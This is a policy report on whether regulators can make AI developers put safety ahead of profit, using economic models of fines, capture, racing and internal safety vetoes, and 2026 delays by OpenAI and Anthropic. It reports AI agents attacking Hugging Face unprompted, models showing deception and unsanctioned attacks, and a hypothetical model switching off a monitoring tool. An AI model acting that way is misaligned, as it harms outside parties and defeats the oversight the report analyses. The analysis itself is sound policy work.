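# Whether a regulator can make the public interest prevail when an AI developer's commercial incentives conflict with safety

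## What it means for the public interest to prevail over profit

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The leading American ones include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. They sell access to their models and have to decide how long to test each new one before it goes into use. Testing takes time, which costs money. If a developer cuts testing short and something goes wrong, much of the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision. Economists call such harm to others an externality, and it is one of the standard reasons governments regulate medicines, aircraft and banks. To do the same for AI, a regulator must be able to get developers to make the safer choice when they stand to gain from the other one.

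### Why a developer's interest and the public's can part

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026. In its filing, it told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing had little about the risks to everyone else, and called for a second prospectus to cover them. The filing focuses on investors because securities law requires a company to tell buyers of its shares how they might lose money. Those buyers can lose no more than they paid for the shares, but people outside the company have no such limit on their losses.

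Those losses could be large. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote afterwards that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents that behaved just as badly might take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

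Competition adds to the problem, because a developer that waits gives its rivals a chance to get ahead. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reported that some users promised to switch to Anthropic when OpenAI held back a model in September 2026, and thought that the companies further behind had huge incentives to "blast through safety concerns". Even a company that cares only about safety can have reason not to stop alone. Roger Dearnaley, commenting under StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, gave the example of a careful company that believes things will go well with a probability of about 80% if it builds advanced AI quickly itself, but only about 60% if somebody else does. That company would expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely. Anthropic made a similar point in a remark relayed by Downes (2026),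 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, saying that a pause by one lab would change little except who the front-runner is.

Investors also value speed. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic as telling investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it automated its own AI research. Jackson saw signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

Safety and profit do not always conflict, though. Competition can also push companies toward responsible practices, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". In a second essay, Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he wrote that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies "almost without fail" become more interested in the practice. A regulator has little to add where this works, so the hard cases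 are those where competition does not encourage responsible practices.

### Terms and a test

A *regulator* is a public body with legal power to set duties for a company and enforce them. A *conflict case* is a decision in which the developer would lose money or position by taking the safer option, and so would not choose it out of self-interest alone. An *internal safety authority* is a person or committee inside a company with the power to delay, change or stop its work on safety grounds, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. *Stop power* is the power to prevent or halt an action rather than just advise against it. An arrangement is *legally binding* if a court or regulator can enforce it, so that the company cannot withdraw it at will.

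A dispute about Anthropic's outside evaluators concerned the last of these definitions. In September 2026 Amodei promised to admit embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators with access to a developer's systems and staff similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026) replied in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that banks admit supervisors only because the government requires it and threatens heavy fines. He also quoted another writer, SE Gyges, who said that Anthropic could revoke any authority held over it by METR, the nonprofit Amodei had named as a possible assessor. An internal safety authority that exists only by company policy has the same weakness. The company could withdraw its stop power at any time, most likely when using it would cost the most.

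In the rest of this report, "the public interest prevails" means that a developer takes the safer option in a conflict case because the regulator made it do so. Judging this requires a comparison with what the developer would have done otherwise. If the safer option was also more profitable, there was no conflict. If managers accepted a loss out of conviction, the regulator didn't cause their choice, and future managers might not do the same. A law that requires only what every company already does doesn't meet the definition either, even if they all comply, because it hasn't changed what they do.

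A regulator can make the public interest prevail without issuing an order. A company that delays a release because it expects a fine has responded to the regulator just as much as one that receives a formal notice. Such cases are hard to spot from outside because observers can see the company behaving well but not why.

### Who settles what the public interest is

People who agree that the public interest should prevail still disagree about what it is, partly because delaying AI can also harm people. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also fears that authoritarian states would build the technology first if democracies stopped. For these reasons he rejects a full pause, though he does want to slow development.

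Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, shares this concern for safety but reaches a different conclusion. He believes that getting the risk very low will take many years of slower development, and he would pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown with China. Much of the disagreement is over a factual question, how long it will take to make very capable systems reliably do what people intend. Nobody can measure that today, and Lifland expects contested judgment calls about risk to be unavoidable for now.

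Amodei and Lifland are closer on who should make those decisions. Amodei would let the government block any release or internal use of a model that puts the public at unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure that guards against "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland sees "many huge problems" with this power but supports it as better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own activities. Karpf objects to Amodei in particular, arguing that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and will last only until they get in the company's way. Jackson objects to any private company making the decision, even when it decides correctly.

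The argument for a public body is strong on this point because a developer is a party to the dispute, and the people who bear the risk cannot vote out its board. Governments have interests of their own, such as staying ahead of a foreign rival, and a regulator can come to serve the industry it oversees (regulatory capture). These problems don't make the developer neutral, but they are grounds for requiring public bodies to publish the reasons for their decisions and for having courts review them.

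The working answer is that a legislature decides how much risk is tolerable, a regulator applies that standard publicly, and courts check the regulator. The regulator therefore need not always choose the slower option. If it weighs a model's benefits against its risks and allows the release, it may have served the public well. The regulator fails when the standard calls for waiting and the developer releases the model anyway.

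### Two voluntary delays

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it was holding back a model named GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorized behavior. Jackson adds that it had scored poorly on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model keeps to what people intend, and was more prone to deception than earlier models. OpenAI had already paused some of its work on Astra in August because of the model line's hacking ability, as Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes, and it paused training of its most advanced models a week before the announcement.

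News outlets disagreed about how final the decision was. The Associated Press called it a delay, while Ray (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI would not release the model. OpenAI planned to build later versions on the same base model, so it gave up one product and kept most of the investment. The previous version, GPT-6 Astra, stayed on sale, although the UK's AI Security Institute had just reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models.

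Two months later, on November 30, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to copy it. It would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved.

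Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland calculated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research would continue. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway.

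Anthropic's decision to delay training may not have been a conflict case. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If the delay caused the rise, then caution was profitable. But there are other possible causes. 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, a report for the Korean outlet iNews24, points to bargain hunting after the shares had fallen below their offer price the week before. AI stocks were also up in general, with Alphabet gaining 7.4%, and Reuters had reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. We can't separate these causes using one day's share price. We also can't use it to determine what the managers expected when they made the decision, and whether this was a conflict case depends on what they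 expected.

OpenAI's decision looks more like a real conflict, because the company lost a planned October release just before its annual developer conference, while customers were threatening to leave.

Neither delay passes the test, because no regulator made it happen. Jackson describes OpenAI's decision as seemingly unilateral, and Amodei calls Anthropic's actions "voluntary and unilateral". Both companies were under pressure. OpenAI made its announcement a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while a voluntary White House accord on AI was being developed. More than 100 protesters had gathered at Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. This pressure may well have influenced the companies, but it imposed no duty that a court could enforce, and each company remained free to change its mind.

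The two delays aren't evidence against regulation either, because no regulator tried and failed to force one. They weaken the objection that no leading developer can afford to wait. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes doesn't, a description that fits both companies.

### An eight-week delay in numbers

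Law could make a difference in a hypothetical case like this one. A developer is about to release a model that switched off a monitoring tool in a few long test runs, and nobody knows why. The safety team asks for eight weeks to find the cause and test again, but a rival will launch a similar model in four weeks.

Suppose waiting eight weeks would cost the company $50 million a week in profit, plus $300 million from customers who leave for the rival, for a total of $700 million. The safety team estimates a 2% chance of a serious incident if the company releases now and 0.2% if it waits. An incident would do $100 billion of damage to outsiders, so waiting avoids $1.8 billion of expected harm. The company expects to bear 5% of that harm through lawsuits and lost reputation, so waiting would save it $90 million. Because this is less than the $700 million it would lose by waiting, the company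 releases now.

The calculation is different for the public. Customers who move to the rival still have a model to use, so most of that $300 million simply goes to the rival. Society loses eight weeks of a better product, worth, say, $600 million to users and the company together. That is well below $1.8 billion, so the public would want the company to wait.

If the chance of an incident is instead 0.5%, falling to 0.05% after the delay, waiting avoids only $450 million of expected harm, and releasing without the delay is better for the public. The right decision therefore depends on a probability that the safety team is best placed to estimate and the sales team has a strong incentive to doubt.

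Law could enter at several points:

1. A duty to test. Without the long test runs, nobody would have found the fault or asked for eight weeks.
2. A duty to report the result to the regulator, or to let embedded assessors see it, so that the people who want to launch are not the only ones who know.
3. Legally binding stop power for an internal safety authority, which turns the team's request into a decision. It would need dismissal protection, a rule that the company may not remove or punish a safety officer for doing the job.
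4. Stop power for the regulator itself, which could refuse the release.
5. A higher price for releasing too early. The company would wait if it expected to bear more than about 39% of the harm instead of 5%. An expected penalty (the size of a penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it) above $610 million would have the same effect; how large real penalties must be is a question for the economic models.
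6. The same duty for the rival. If both companies have to wait, the $300 million loss disappears. The other $400 million remains and is still far more than $90 million, so in this example ending the race would not be enough.
7. Power to order the model off the market after release, which limits the damage but comes too late for the first victims.

These measures depend on each other. A regulator that can block a release but never sees the test results has no grounds for using that power. A safety officer may see everything, but the company can still overrule the officer if it faces no consequences for doing so.

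### What each kind of evidence can show

No one has yet run a controlled test of whether a regulator can constrain a frontier developer, so most of the evidence comes from theory and from other industries. Economic models can show under what conditions a fine or a veto would change a company's choice, but they cannot establish that those conditions hold. Legal texts establish who has the formal power to stop a developer, but not how often anyone uses it.

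Field experiments, in which researchers randomly assign companies different inspection or audit rules, give the clearest evidence of cause, but the companies studied are in much simpler businesses than AI. Statistical studies cover more companies and longer periods, but strictly supervised companies usually differ from others in ways that also affect the result. Accident inquiries can use internal documents and sworn testimony to reconstruct who knew of a danger and who overruled them. These inquiries are a biased sample because they leave out cases in which a safety officer prevented the disaster.

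The record of AI developers and governments is the most direct evidence but also the most limited. It covers only a few years, many of the safety measures are voluntary, and much of what outsiders know about those measures comes from the companies.

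## What economic models say about fines, inspection and capture

In the eight-week example, waiting would have cost the company $610 million more than it saved, so an expected penalty above that amount would have made the company wait. The fine itself would have to be a good deal larger, because the company might never have to pay it.

### When a fine deters

Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), first published in 1968, treats lawbreaking as an ordinary economic choice in which people break a law when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in other ways. The theory covers tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as robbery, and it is easy to apply to a company deciding when to release a product.

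Let G be what the company gains by breaking the rule, F the fine, and p the chance that the regulator detects the violation and makes the company pay. With probability p the company ends up with G − F. Otherwise it keeps all of G. If the company cares only about the average outcome, which economists call being risk neutral, breaking the rule is worth

p(G − F) + (1 − p)G = G − pF.

A fine F deters the company only if it exceeds G/p, where G is what the company gains by breaking the rule and p is the probability that it is caught and fined. If releasing early is worth $300 million and p is 20%, the fine must exceed $1.5 billion. If p is 10%, it must exceed $3 billion.

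| Chance of detection and payment | Fine needed for a $300 million gain | Fine needed for the $610 million gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $300 million | $610 million |
| 50% | $600 million | $1.22 billion |
| 20% | $1.5 billion | $3.05 billion |
| 10% | $3 billion | $6.1 billion |

Fines in AI laws range from about $1 million to a few percent of a company's turnover. A company that takes in $10 billion a quarter earns $1 million in about 13 minutes, and a fine of that size would not outweigh a $300 million gain even if the company were certain to pay it. A cap of 3% of turnover would allow a fine of $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in annual sales. With a 20% chance (p) of having to pay it, the expected fine only equals the gain, and with a 10% chance it is half the gain. These figures assume that the regulator always imposes the maximum.

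If a regulator notices half of all violations, proves 60% of those and collects on two thirds of the ones it proves, the probability p that a violator pays is 20%. Delay weakens the fine further. A company that discounts the future at 10% a year treats a dollar due in five years as 62 cents today, so the fine needed to deter it rises from $1.5 billion to about $2.4 billion. Nobody has measured p for frontier developers. It is probably high when a company fails to publish a document that the law requires, and very low when the violation is a bad test result that only its own staff have seen.

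Inspection raises p, so smaller fines are enough to deter. At 80%, a fine of just over $375 million would deter the $300 million violation. But inspectors cost money, while a fine only transfers it. Becker recognized that if offenders are risk neutral, the cheapest policy is to catch almost nobody and punish those few enormously. He didn't think real offenders were risk neutral. State data on seven serious crimes suggested that the chance of conviction usually deterred people more than the severity of the punishment did. Whether that holds for executives at an AI company is unknown, although a manager whose bonus depends on this year's launch may well care little about a fine that arrives after he has left.

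A fine need not stop every violation. If the regulator sets it at the harm to others divided by p, the company pays for the harm on average and will break the rule only when its gain is greater than the harm. This would lead to the right decision in both versions of the eight-week example, even the one where the risk is low and the public is better off with an early release. But the regulator would have to know how much harm to expect, and the company's safety team knows more about that than the regulator does.

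### Harms too large to pay for

A company cannot pay more than it has. Shavell (1986) studied this limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. An electricity company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because it can lose only $100 million. The deterrence condition therefore has to use the fine or the company's assets, whichever is smaller. A startup with $1 billion in assets and a 20% chance of paying faces an expected penalty of at most $200 million, so no fine would deter it from taking a $300 million gain.

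Large developers have far more than that, but the harms at issue may be larger still. Suppose the law in the eight-week example penalized the company only after an incident. Releasing early raises the chance of an incident by 1.8 percentage points, so to create an expected penalty of $610 million, the law would have to take about $34 billion from the company after an incident, on top of the $5 billion it already expects to lose. The very worst outcomes might also leave no functioning court to collect the penalty.

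A penalty for releasing without the required tests can be much smaller than a penalty for the resulting harm and still deter the company. In *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, Shavell (2003) gave the example of an act that brings a benefit of 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. A penalty that applies only if the harm occurs will not deter anyone with assets below 500, but a penalty that is certain to follow the act itself can deter anyone with assets of at least 50. For the AI company, the same change reduces the necessary penalty from $34 billion to $610 million if detection is certain, or to about $3 billion if it is 20% likely.

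Shavell's 1986 model gives another reason to penalize careless conduct itself. Taking more care only makes liability less likely if a company is liable for any harm it causes, but removes liability altogether if the company is liable only when it falls below a standard of care. Companies will therefore meet the standard even when their assets are somewhat smaller than the harm they could cause. This works only if a court or regulator can define proper care, which is still difficult for frontier AI.

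Compulsory insurance is another possible remedy. If insurers can observe how careful a company is and charge accordingly, companies in the model take the right amount of care. If insurers cannot observe it, fully insured companies take no care, because nothing they do affects what they pay. An insurer can check whether a hotel has sprinklers, but would have much more trouble judging whether eight weeks of testing had found the cause of a fault in an AI model. Shavell also considered requiring a minimum level of assets, which would shut out small companies that could pay for the expected harm but not for the worst case. He also considered prison sentences, which can deter people who have no money left to lose but are expensive for society.

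### How a power to stop differs

A fine may take money from the company after it has made the $300 million, while an order issued before the release prevents it from making that money. The size of the company's assets therefore matters much less with an order.

The company could ignore the order, so there must be a penalty for ignoring it. Selling a model is a public act, so a regulator would almost certainly notice an unauthorized release. With p close to 100%, a penalty slightly above $300 million would be enough. Requiring approval in advance replaces a violation that is hard to detect, such as skipping a test, with one that is easy to detect. The advantage is much weaker for models a company uses only internally, because outsiders may not know about them.

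In his 2003 analysis, Shavell favors prevention where penalties are weak, and he mentions court orders against companies that could do great harm but own little. He favors waiting and penalizing where the state knows less than the company, because the state might otherwise prevent harmless acts. Regulators of frontier AI have weak penalties and also know less than the companies they regulate.

In the eight-week example, delaying the high-risk model brings society a net benefit of $1.2 billion, while delaying the low-risk model brings a net loss of $150 million. A regulator that cannot tell them apart does better by delaying both if more than about one in nine such models is high-risk. That threshold depends on the example's invented figures, and nobody knows the real ones. A regulator with access to the test results would rely less on the threshold.

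Fines, liability and advance approval can also work together. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, found that combining regulation and liability is generally better than using either alone. Regulation alone falls short because the regulator lacks information, and liability alone does because victims may not sue or the company may be unable to pay.

### Capture

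In 1971 George Stigler, another Chicago economist, challenged the assumption made so far that the regulator wants the public interest to prevail. In *The theory of economic regulation*, he argued that an industry usually acquires regulation for itself and that the regulation is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". In his account, an industry most wants the state to give it control over who may enter its market. Subsidies are less attractive because they draw in new companies that take a share. He pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

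Stigler also compared the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks and where railroads faced less competition from trucks because they carried freight over longer distances. This fits a theory in which interest groups shape the rules. But limits were also looser where roads were better, which would also be true if states were trying to protect their roads. These correlations can't show which groups sought which limits.

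Applied to AI, the theory predicts that established developers will support licences that newcomers cannot afford. Karpf's complaint that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic is an argument of this kind. When commercial incentives conflict with safety, however, the more direct danger is that developers persuade the regulator to demand less. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, call this corrosive capture and think it is now considerably more common than the kind that keeps competitors out.

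Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, explained capture through information. Their model has three levels: a legislature, an agency and a company. The agency sometimes learns things about the company that the legislature can't see, and it can choose not to report them. Suppose an inspector finds a test result that would delay a release worth $300 million. The company would spend up to that amount to keep the result hidden. It can't safely hand over cash, so it hints at a well-paid job, which costs the company two dollars for each dollar of benefit to the inspector. The inspector could then gain up to $150 million by staying silent, more than any government will pay as a bonus for honest reporting.

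One response in the model is to reduce what the company stands to gain from regulation, so that it benefits less from an inspector's silence. For AI, a regulator could get a similar effect by having several people who don't answer to each other see the same test results, since the company would have to win over all of them. Laffont and Tirole also found that an interest group has more power when it benefits from the legislature's ignorance, as a developer with a bad test result does. How far this applies to AI depends on how often inspectors learn something the public doesn't and how easily a company can reward them for silence, neither of which anyone has measured.

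Regulators can be captured without a bribe or a job offer, by coming to share an industry's worldview and sincerely believing that they serve the public by helping it. This cultural capture seems a real possibility where regulators and developers come from the same small group of specialists.

Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that much of the older research found capture too easily, inferring it from the mere fact that an industry had gained from a rule. Almost any rule benefits somebody. To establish capture, they would require a model of the public interest that evidence could prove wrong, a shift in policy away from that interest, and proof that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused it. A famous 1892 letter, in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president to make use of the new railroad regulator, fails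 this test because it shows only what Olney expected to happen.

Moss and Carpenter also separate weak capture, where a rule does less good than it could, from strong capture, where the public would be better off without the rule or with a complete replacement. In the high-risk version of the eight-week example, capture would have to destroy two thirds of the benefit of a mandatory delay before abolishing the rule made sense. They suspect that strong capture is quite rare. Their evidence comes mostly from American agencies, and they accept that they may miss some real cases by requiring proof of intent. An AI regulator would also oversee only a few companies and depend on them for much of its information, which makes capture harder to prevent and to prove.

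Several of the defenses they list would be available to such a regulator, including judicial review, public comment on proposed rules, independent experts, and staff whose job is to argue against the agency's preferred view. One proposal in their book is for a White House office to review an agency's failures to act as well as its actions. This matters because corrosive capture often consists of a regulator doing nothing.

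### The escalation ladder

A regulator may also fail to act because its only penalty is too severe. Suppose the only penalty is to take all of a company's models off the market for a month. A company with $10 billion in quarterly revenue would lose about $3.3 billion in sales. If the company thinks there is only a 5% chance that the regulator would do this, its expected loss is about $165 million, too little to outweigh a $300 million gain. A $500 million fine that the regulator would impose 70% of the time has an expected cost of $350 million, which is more than the gain.

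Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) proposed an escalation ladder to solve this problem, drawn as a pyramid because the regulator should settle most cases at the bottom. The regulator begins with persuasion, then sends a warning, then imposes civil and criminal penalties, and finally suspends or revokes the company's licence. It moves up when the company resists and back down when the company cooperates. Each step makes the threat of the next more credible. Few politicians would defend closing a company over a late report, but many would defend it if the company had already ignored a warning and two fines.

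The reasoning comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players both do well if they cooperate, but each is tempted to cheat. A regulator that trusts every company gets cheated, while one that punishes every company wastes money and drives companies that were willing to comply to resist. Tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, avoids both problems if the players expect to keep meeting. Ayres and Braithwaite would also give public interest groups access to the regulator's information and a place in its negotiations with companies, to make capture harder.

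The ladder works better for late reports and incomplete testing plans, where a second chance does little harm, than for the release of a dangerous model. If the regulator allows three weeks for an answer to its question and three more for a response to its warning, six weeks of an eight-week dispute pass before it issues an order, and by then the model may be on sale. For releases, the regulator would need the power to impose a temporary hold first and negotiate afterwards. The theory also relies on the company caring about its future dealings with the regulator, and a developer that believes its next model will decide the whole race may not care.

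### Racing developers

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory no better than a disaster.

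Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader's advantage in capability is d. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − d. The follower prefers to let the leader win only if (1 − e)s is at least s − d, where e is the level of enmity, so the leader can stay ahead only if s is no higher than d/e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level can be no higher than 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can be completely safe.

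More teams usually mean more danger, because the leader's advantage shrinks. If capabilities are spread at random over a fixed range, the average gap between the top two teams is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that risk can rise when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is just behind has a reason to skimp on safety. This is an argument for sending some test results to a regulator in confidence instead of publishing them.

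The model treats the race as a single contest with one winner and assumes that each unit of safety slows a developer by the same amount. Real developers release models repeatedly and learn from them, and nobody has measured the trade-off between safety and speed. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and colleagues modeled companies that copy whichever strategies are doing well. They found that the outcome depends heavily on the length of the race. When a company can reach dominance quickly, companies that ignore safety win at society's expense, and regulation can help. Under other conditions, safe behavior spreads without regulation, and in some long races, requiring every company to be careful leaves society worse off because it delays useful technology.

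Later studies added the regulator as a player with its own costs. Zainab Alalawi and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, modeled users, developers and regulators together and found that developers become trustworthy only if regulators have a reason to do their job well. That reason can be government rewards for good regulators or users' refusal to trust AI when regulation is poor. Alessio Buscemi and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Trust AI Regulation?*, had language models play these roles. The simulated players trusted less and cheated more than the equations predicted, and the results varied with the language model used. Such simulations are therefore poor evidence of how real companies would respond to a proposed rule, though they can help researchers look for problems in it.

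### If the work moves abroad

If a country regulates the sale of a model, a developer can't escape the rule by training the model elsewhere and would have to give up that market. This partly answers the most common objection to a country regulating alone, which is that developers will move their work abroad. Suppose a company with $50 billion in annual sales and a 20% profit margin expects the rule to cause two delays a year, each costing $300 million. It would lose less by complying than by leaving any market that supplies more than 6% of its sales. The United States and the European Union could probably impose such a rule, but a small country could not. Even under such a rule, the company might release the model on time everywhere else, and an AI system that hijacks computers could still reach people in the regulated country.

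A rule about training or internal use covers more of what a company does, but only where the regulator has jurisdiction. Data centers take years to build, and their owners cannot easily move the power supply or the staff. A government can also restrict chip exports. These obstacles make a developer unlikely to move quickly, but nobody has a good measurement of how much regulation would make one leave over several years.

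A foreign rival could also pull ahead while the domestic company waits. This fear is behind Amodei's refusal to support a full pause, and the racing model can help examine it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman left out the regulator, but adding one is simple. If the lead stays at 0.2 and enmity at 0.5, but the law requires the leader to choose a safety level of 0.9, the foreign follower overtakes it. Because the leader has slowed down, the follower can win with a safety level of just under 0.7. The regulated company loses the race, as feared, but the chance of disaster falls from 60% to about 30%.

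The leader's government might still reject this bargain. If it shares the company's enmity, it values the original race at 0.4 and the foreign victory at only 0.35. The result also requires a follower that fears disaster as much as the leader does and uses the extra time for safety. Dearnaley's example of the careful company assumed a rival whose level of safety was fixed, in which case slowing only the leader makes things worse. The disagreement is about how foreign developers would respond to a slower American leader, which nobody has measured either.

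An agreement between governments would remove much of the problem by slowing both sides, which is why Lifland wants the United States to negotiate with China. The deterrence condition applies to countries too. Each would have to believe that the other could detect a secret training run and would respond strongly enough to cancel the gain. No court can reliably fine a great power, so the most likely penalty is that the other country resumes its own work. That deters cheating only if the cheater's head start is still small when the other country finds out.

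## What economic models say about a safety officer with a veto

The models of fines and races treat a developer as a single decision-maker. In a real company, the people who find a fault in an AI system are often not the people who decide when to release it, and the two groups may want different things. A law could use this difference by giving a safety officer the power to stop a release. How much this helps depends on what the officer knows and what happens to her when she uses the power.

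### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the actual control over decisions. A company's directors can reject the chief executive's plans, for example, but they usually know less than he does and often approve whatever he proposes.

In their model, a principal has the right to decide and an agent proposes projects. To apply it here, let the principal be a safety officer with a veto and let the agent be the managers who want to release a model. With probability E, the officer finds out for herself which option is best and chooses it, which is worth B to her. Otherwise she relies on the managers. They know the options with probability e, and the one they recommend is worth on average a fraction α of B to her. Leaving aside the cost of her own investigation, she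 can expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB.

If the managers control all the information, E is 0 and the safety officer gets only eαB. She would get the same if she had no veto and the managers made the decision themselves.

An officer in that position approves what the managers propose because blocking it blindly would do more harm. Suppose ten of a hundred models are like the high-risk one in the eight-week example and ninety are like the low-risk one. Delaying all of them would gain society $12 billion on the ten and lose it $13.5 billion on the ninety, so an officer who cared only about the public but couldn't tell the models apart would approve all hundred. If she could investigate one in five, she would catch two of the ten on average, and if she had every test result, she would catch all ten.

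A veto can also make managers less willing to share what they know. In the model, they help the principal learn more only if they expect to gain more from her informed decision than from getting their own way while she is uninformed. When the two sides want very different things, the managers keep quiet, and they would tell her more if she could not overrule them. Similarly, staff who talk freely to a safety adviser may be more guarded with a safety officer who can cancel their launch.

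Aghion and Tirole mention a partial solution in a footnote. If one of the options would harm the principal, and the agent can prove he isn't proposing it, she can refuse to approve anything until he does. A safety officer could block every release until the managers hand over the test results. Managers with good results would show them, so she could treat a refusal as a warning. This works for evidence the officer can check, such as logs and raw scores, but much less well for an engineer's opinion that the team has found the cause of a fault. She would also need a legal right to see all the records, or the managers could show her only the favorable ones.

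A veto is also weaker when the officer is rushed or overworked. In the model, the sooner a product will become obsolete, the less time the principal spends checking it, and a principal with many subordinates learns less about each one's work. An officer with several models to review and a rival four weeks from launch will probably look at each only briefly. Even full access may not be enough for an officer to recognize a problem. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) recounts that OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorized internet traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

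The model also gives a reason to let a safety team's decisions stand. People investigate more when nobody can overrule them, because their findings are sure to affect the decision. A safety team has less reason to spend weeks tracing a fault if the chief executive can reverse any of its decisions.

Aghion and Tirole offered little systematic evidence for these claims, since real authority is hard to measure. Counting how often a boss overrules subordinates misses the proposals they never make because they expect a refusal, so an unused veto could be powerless or very effective.

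### Collusion inside the company

An officer who knows about a problem may still not report it. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985, published as a journal article in 1986) uses the three-level structure that Tirole and Laffont later applied to a legislature, an agency and a company. In one example, a production engineer checks a sample of a worker's pieces and tells their employer how many are faulty. If the employer can see every payment between the engineer and the worker, he can get honest reports by paying the engineer a fixed salary, because she then gains nothing by lying. If the worker can secretly reward her, she reports few faults whatever she finds, and the two share the proceeds. If the employer can observe only that the pieces arrived, her reports are worthless and he does better not to hire her.

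As with regulators, the reward is seldom money. Tirole mentions foremen who cover for their workers in return for a quiet workshop, and defense contractors who give jobs to officials they have dealt with. Affection and respect can also serve as rewards. In an AI company, research managers could offer a head of safety a bigger team or pleasant working relations. If she owns shares that rise when a model launches, she has a reason to approve the launch even without such offers.

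*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds to the model the possibility that a supervisor agrees not to look in the first place. For an AI developer, this would mean never ordering the long test runs, so that there is no bad result to hide.

Tirole expected collusion to be easier between people who work together for a long time, because each can return the other's favors later. He thought this could explain why organizations move supervisors between jobs, hire outside consultants and replace discretion with fixed rules. A rule against launching any model that has switched off a monitoring tool would leave an officer with fewer favors to offer. But a newly moved officer knows less about the models, which gives the managers more real authority. Tirole presented his evidence as casual. It came from studies of French workshops, writing on American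 defense contracts and everyday observation.

His employer also wants to hear the truth. When safety conflicts with profit, the chief executive and even the board may prefer not to hear it, since acting on it would cost the company money. The officer's findings then have to reach someone who wants them, such as a regulator.

### Pay and measurable goals

Pay can distort the work of honest people as well. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modeled a worker who divides her attention among several tasks, only some of which her employer can measure. If an hour of work takes the same effort on any task, she will spend it where the pay is highest. If a company pays even a small bonus for launching on time but can't measure how carefully employees investigate strange results, the bonus will draw their attention toward the launch, because careful investigation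 earns them nothing extra.

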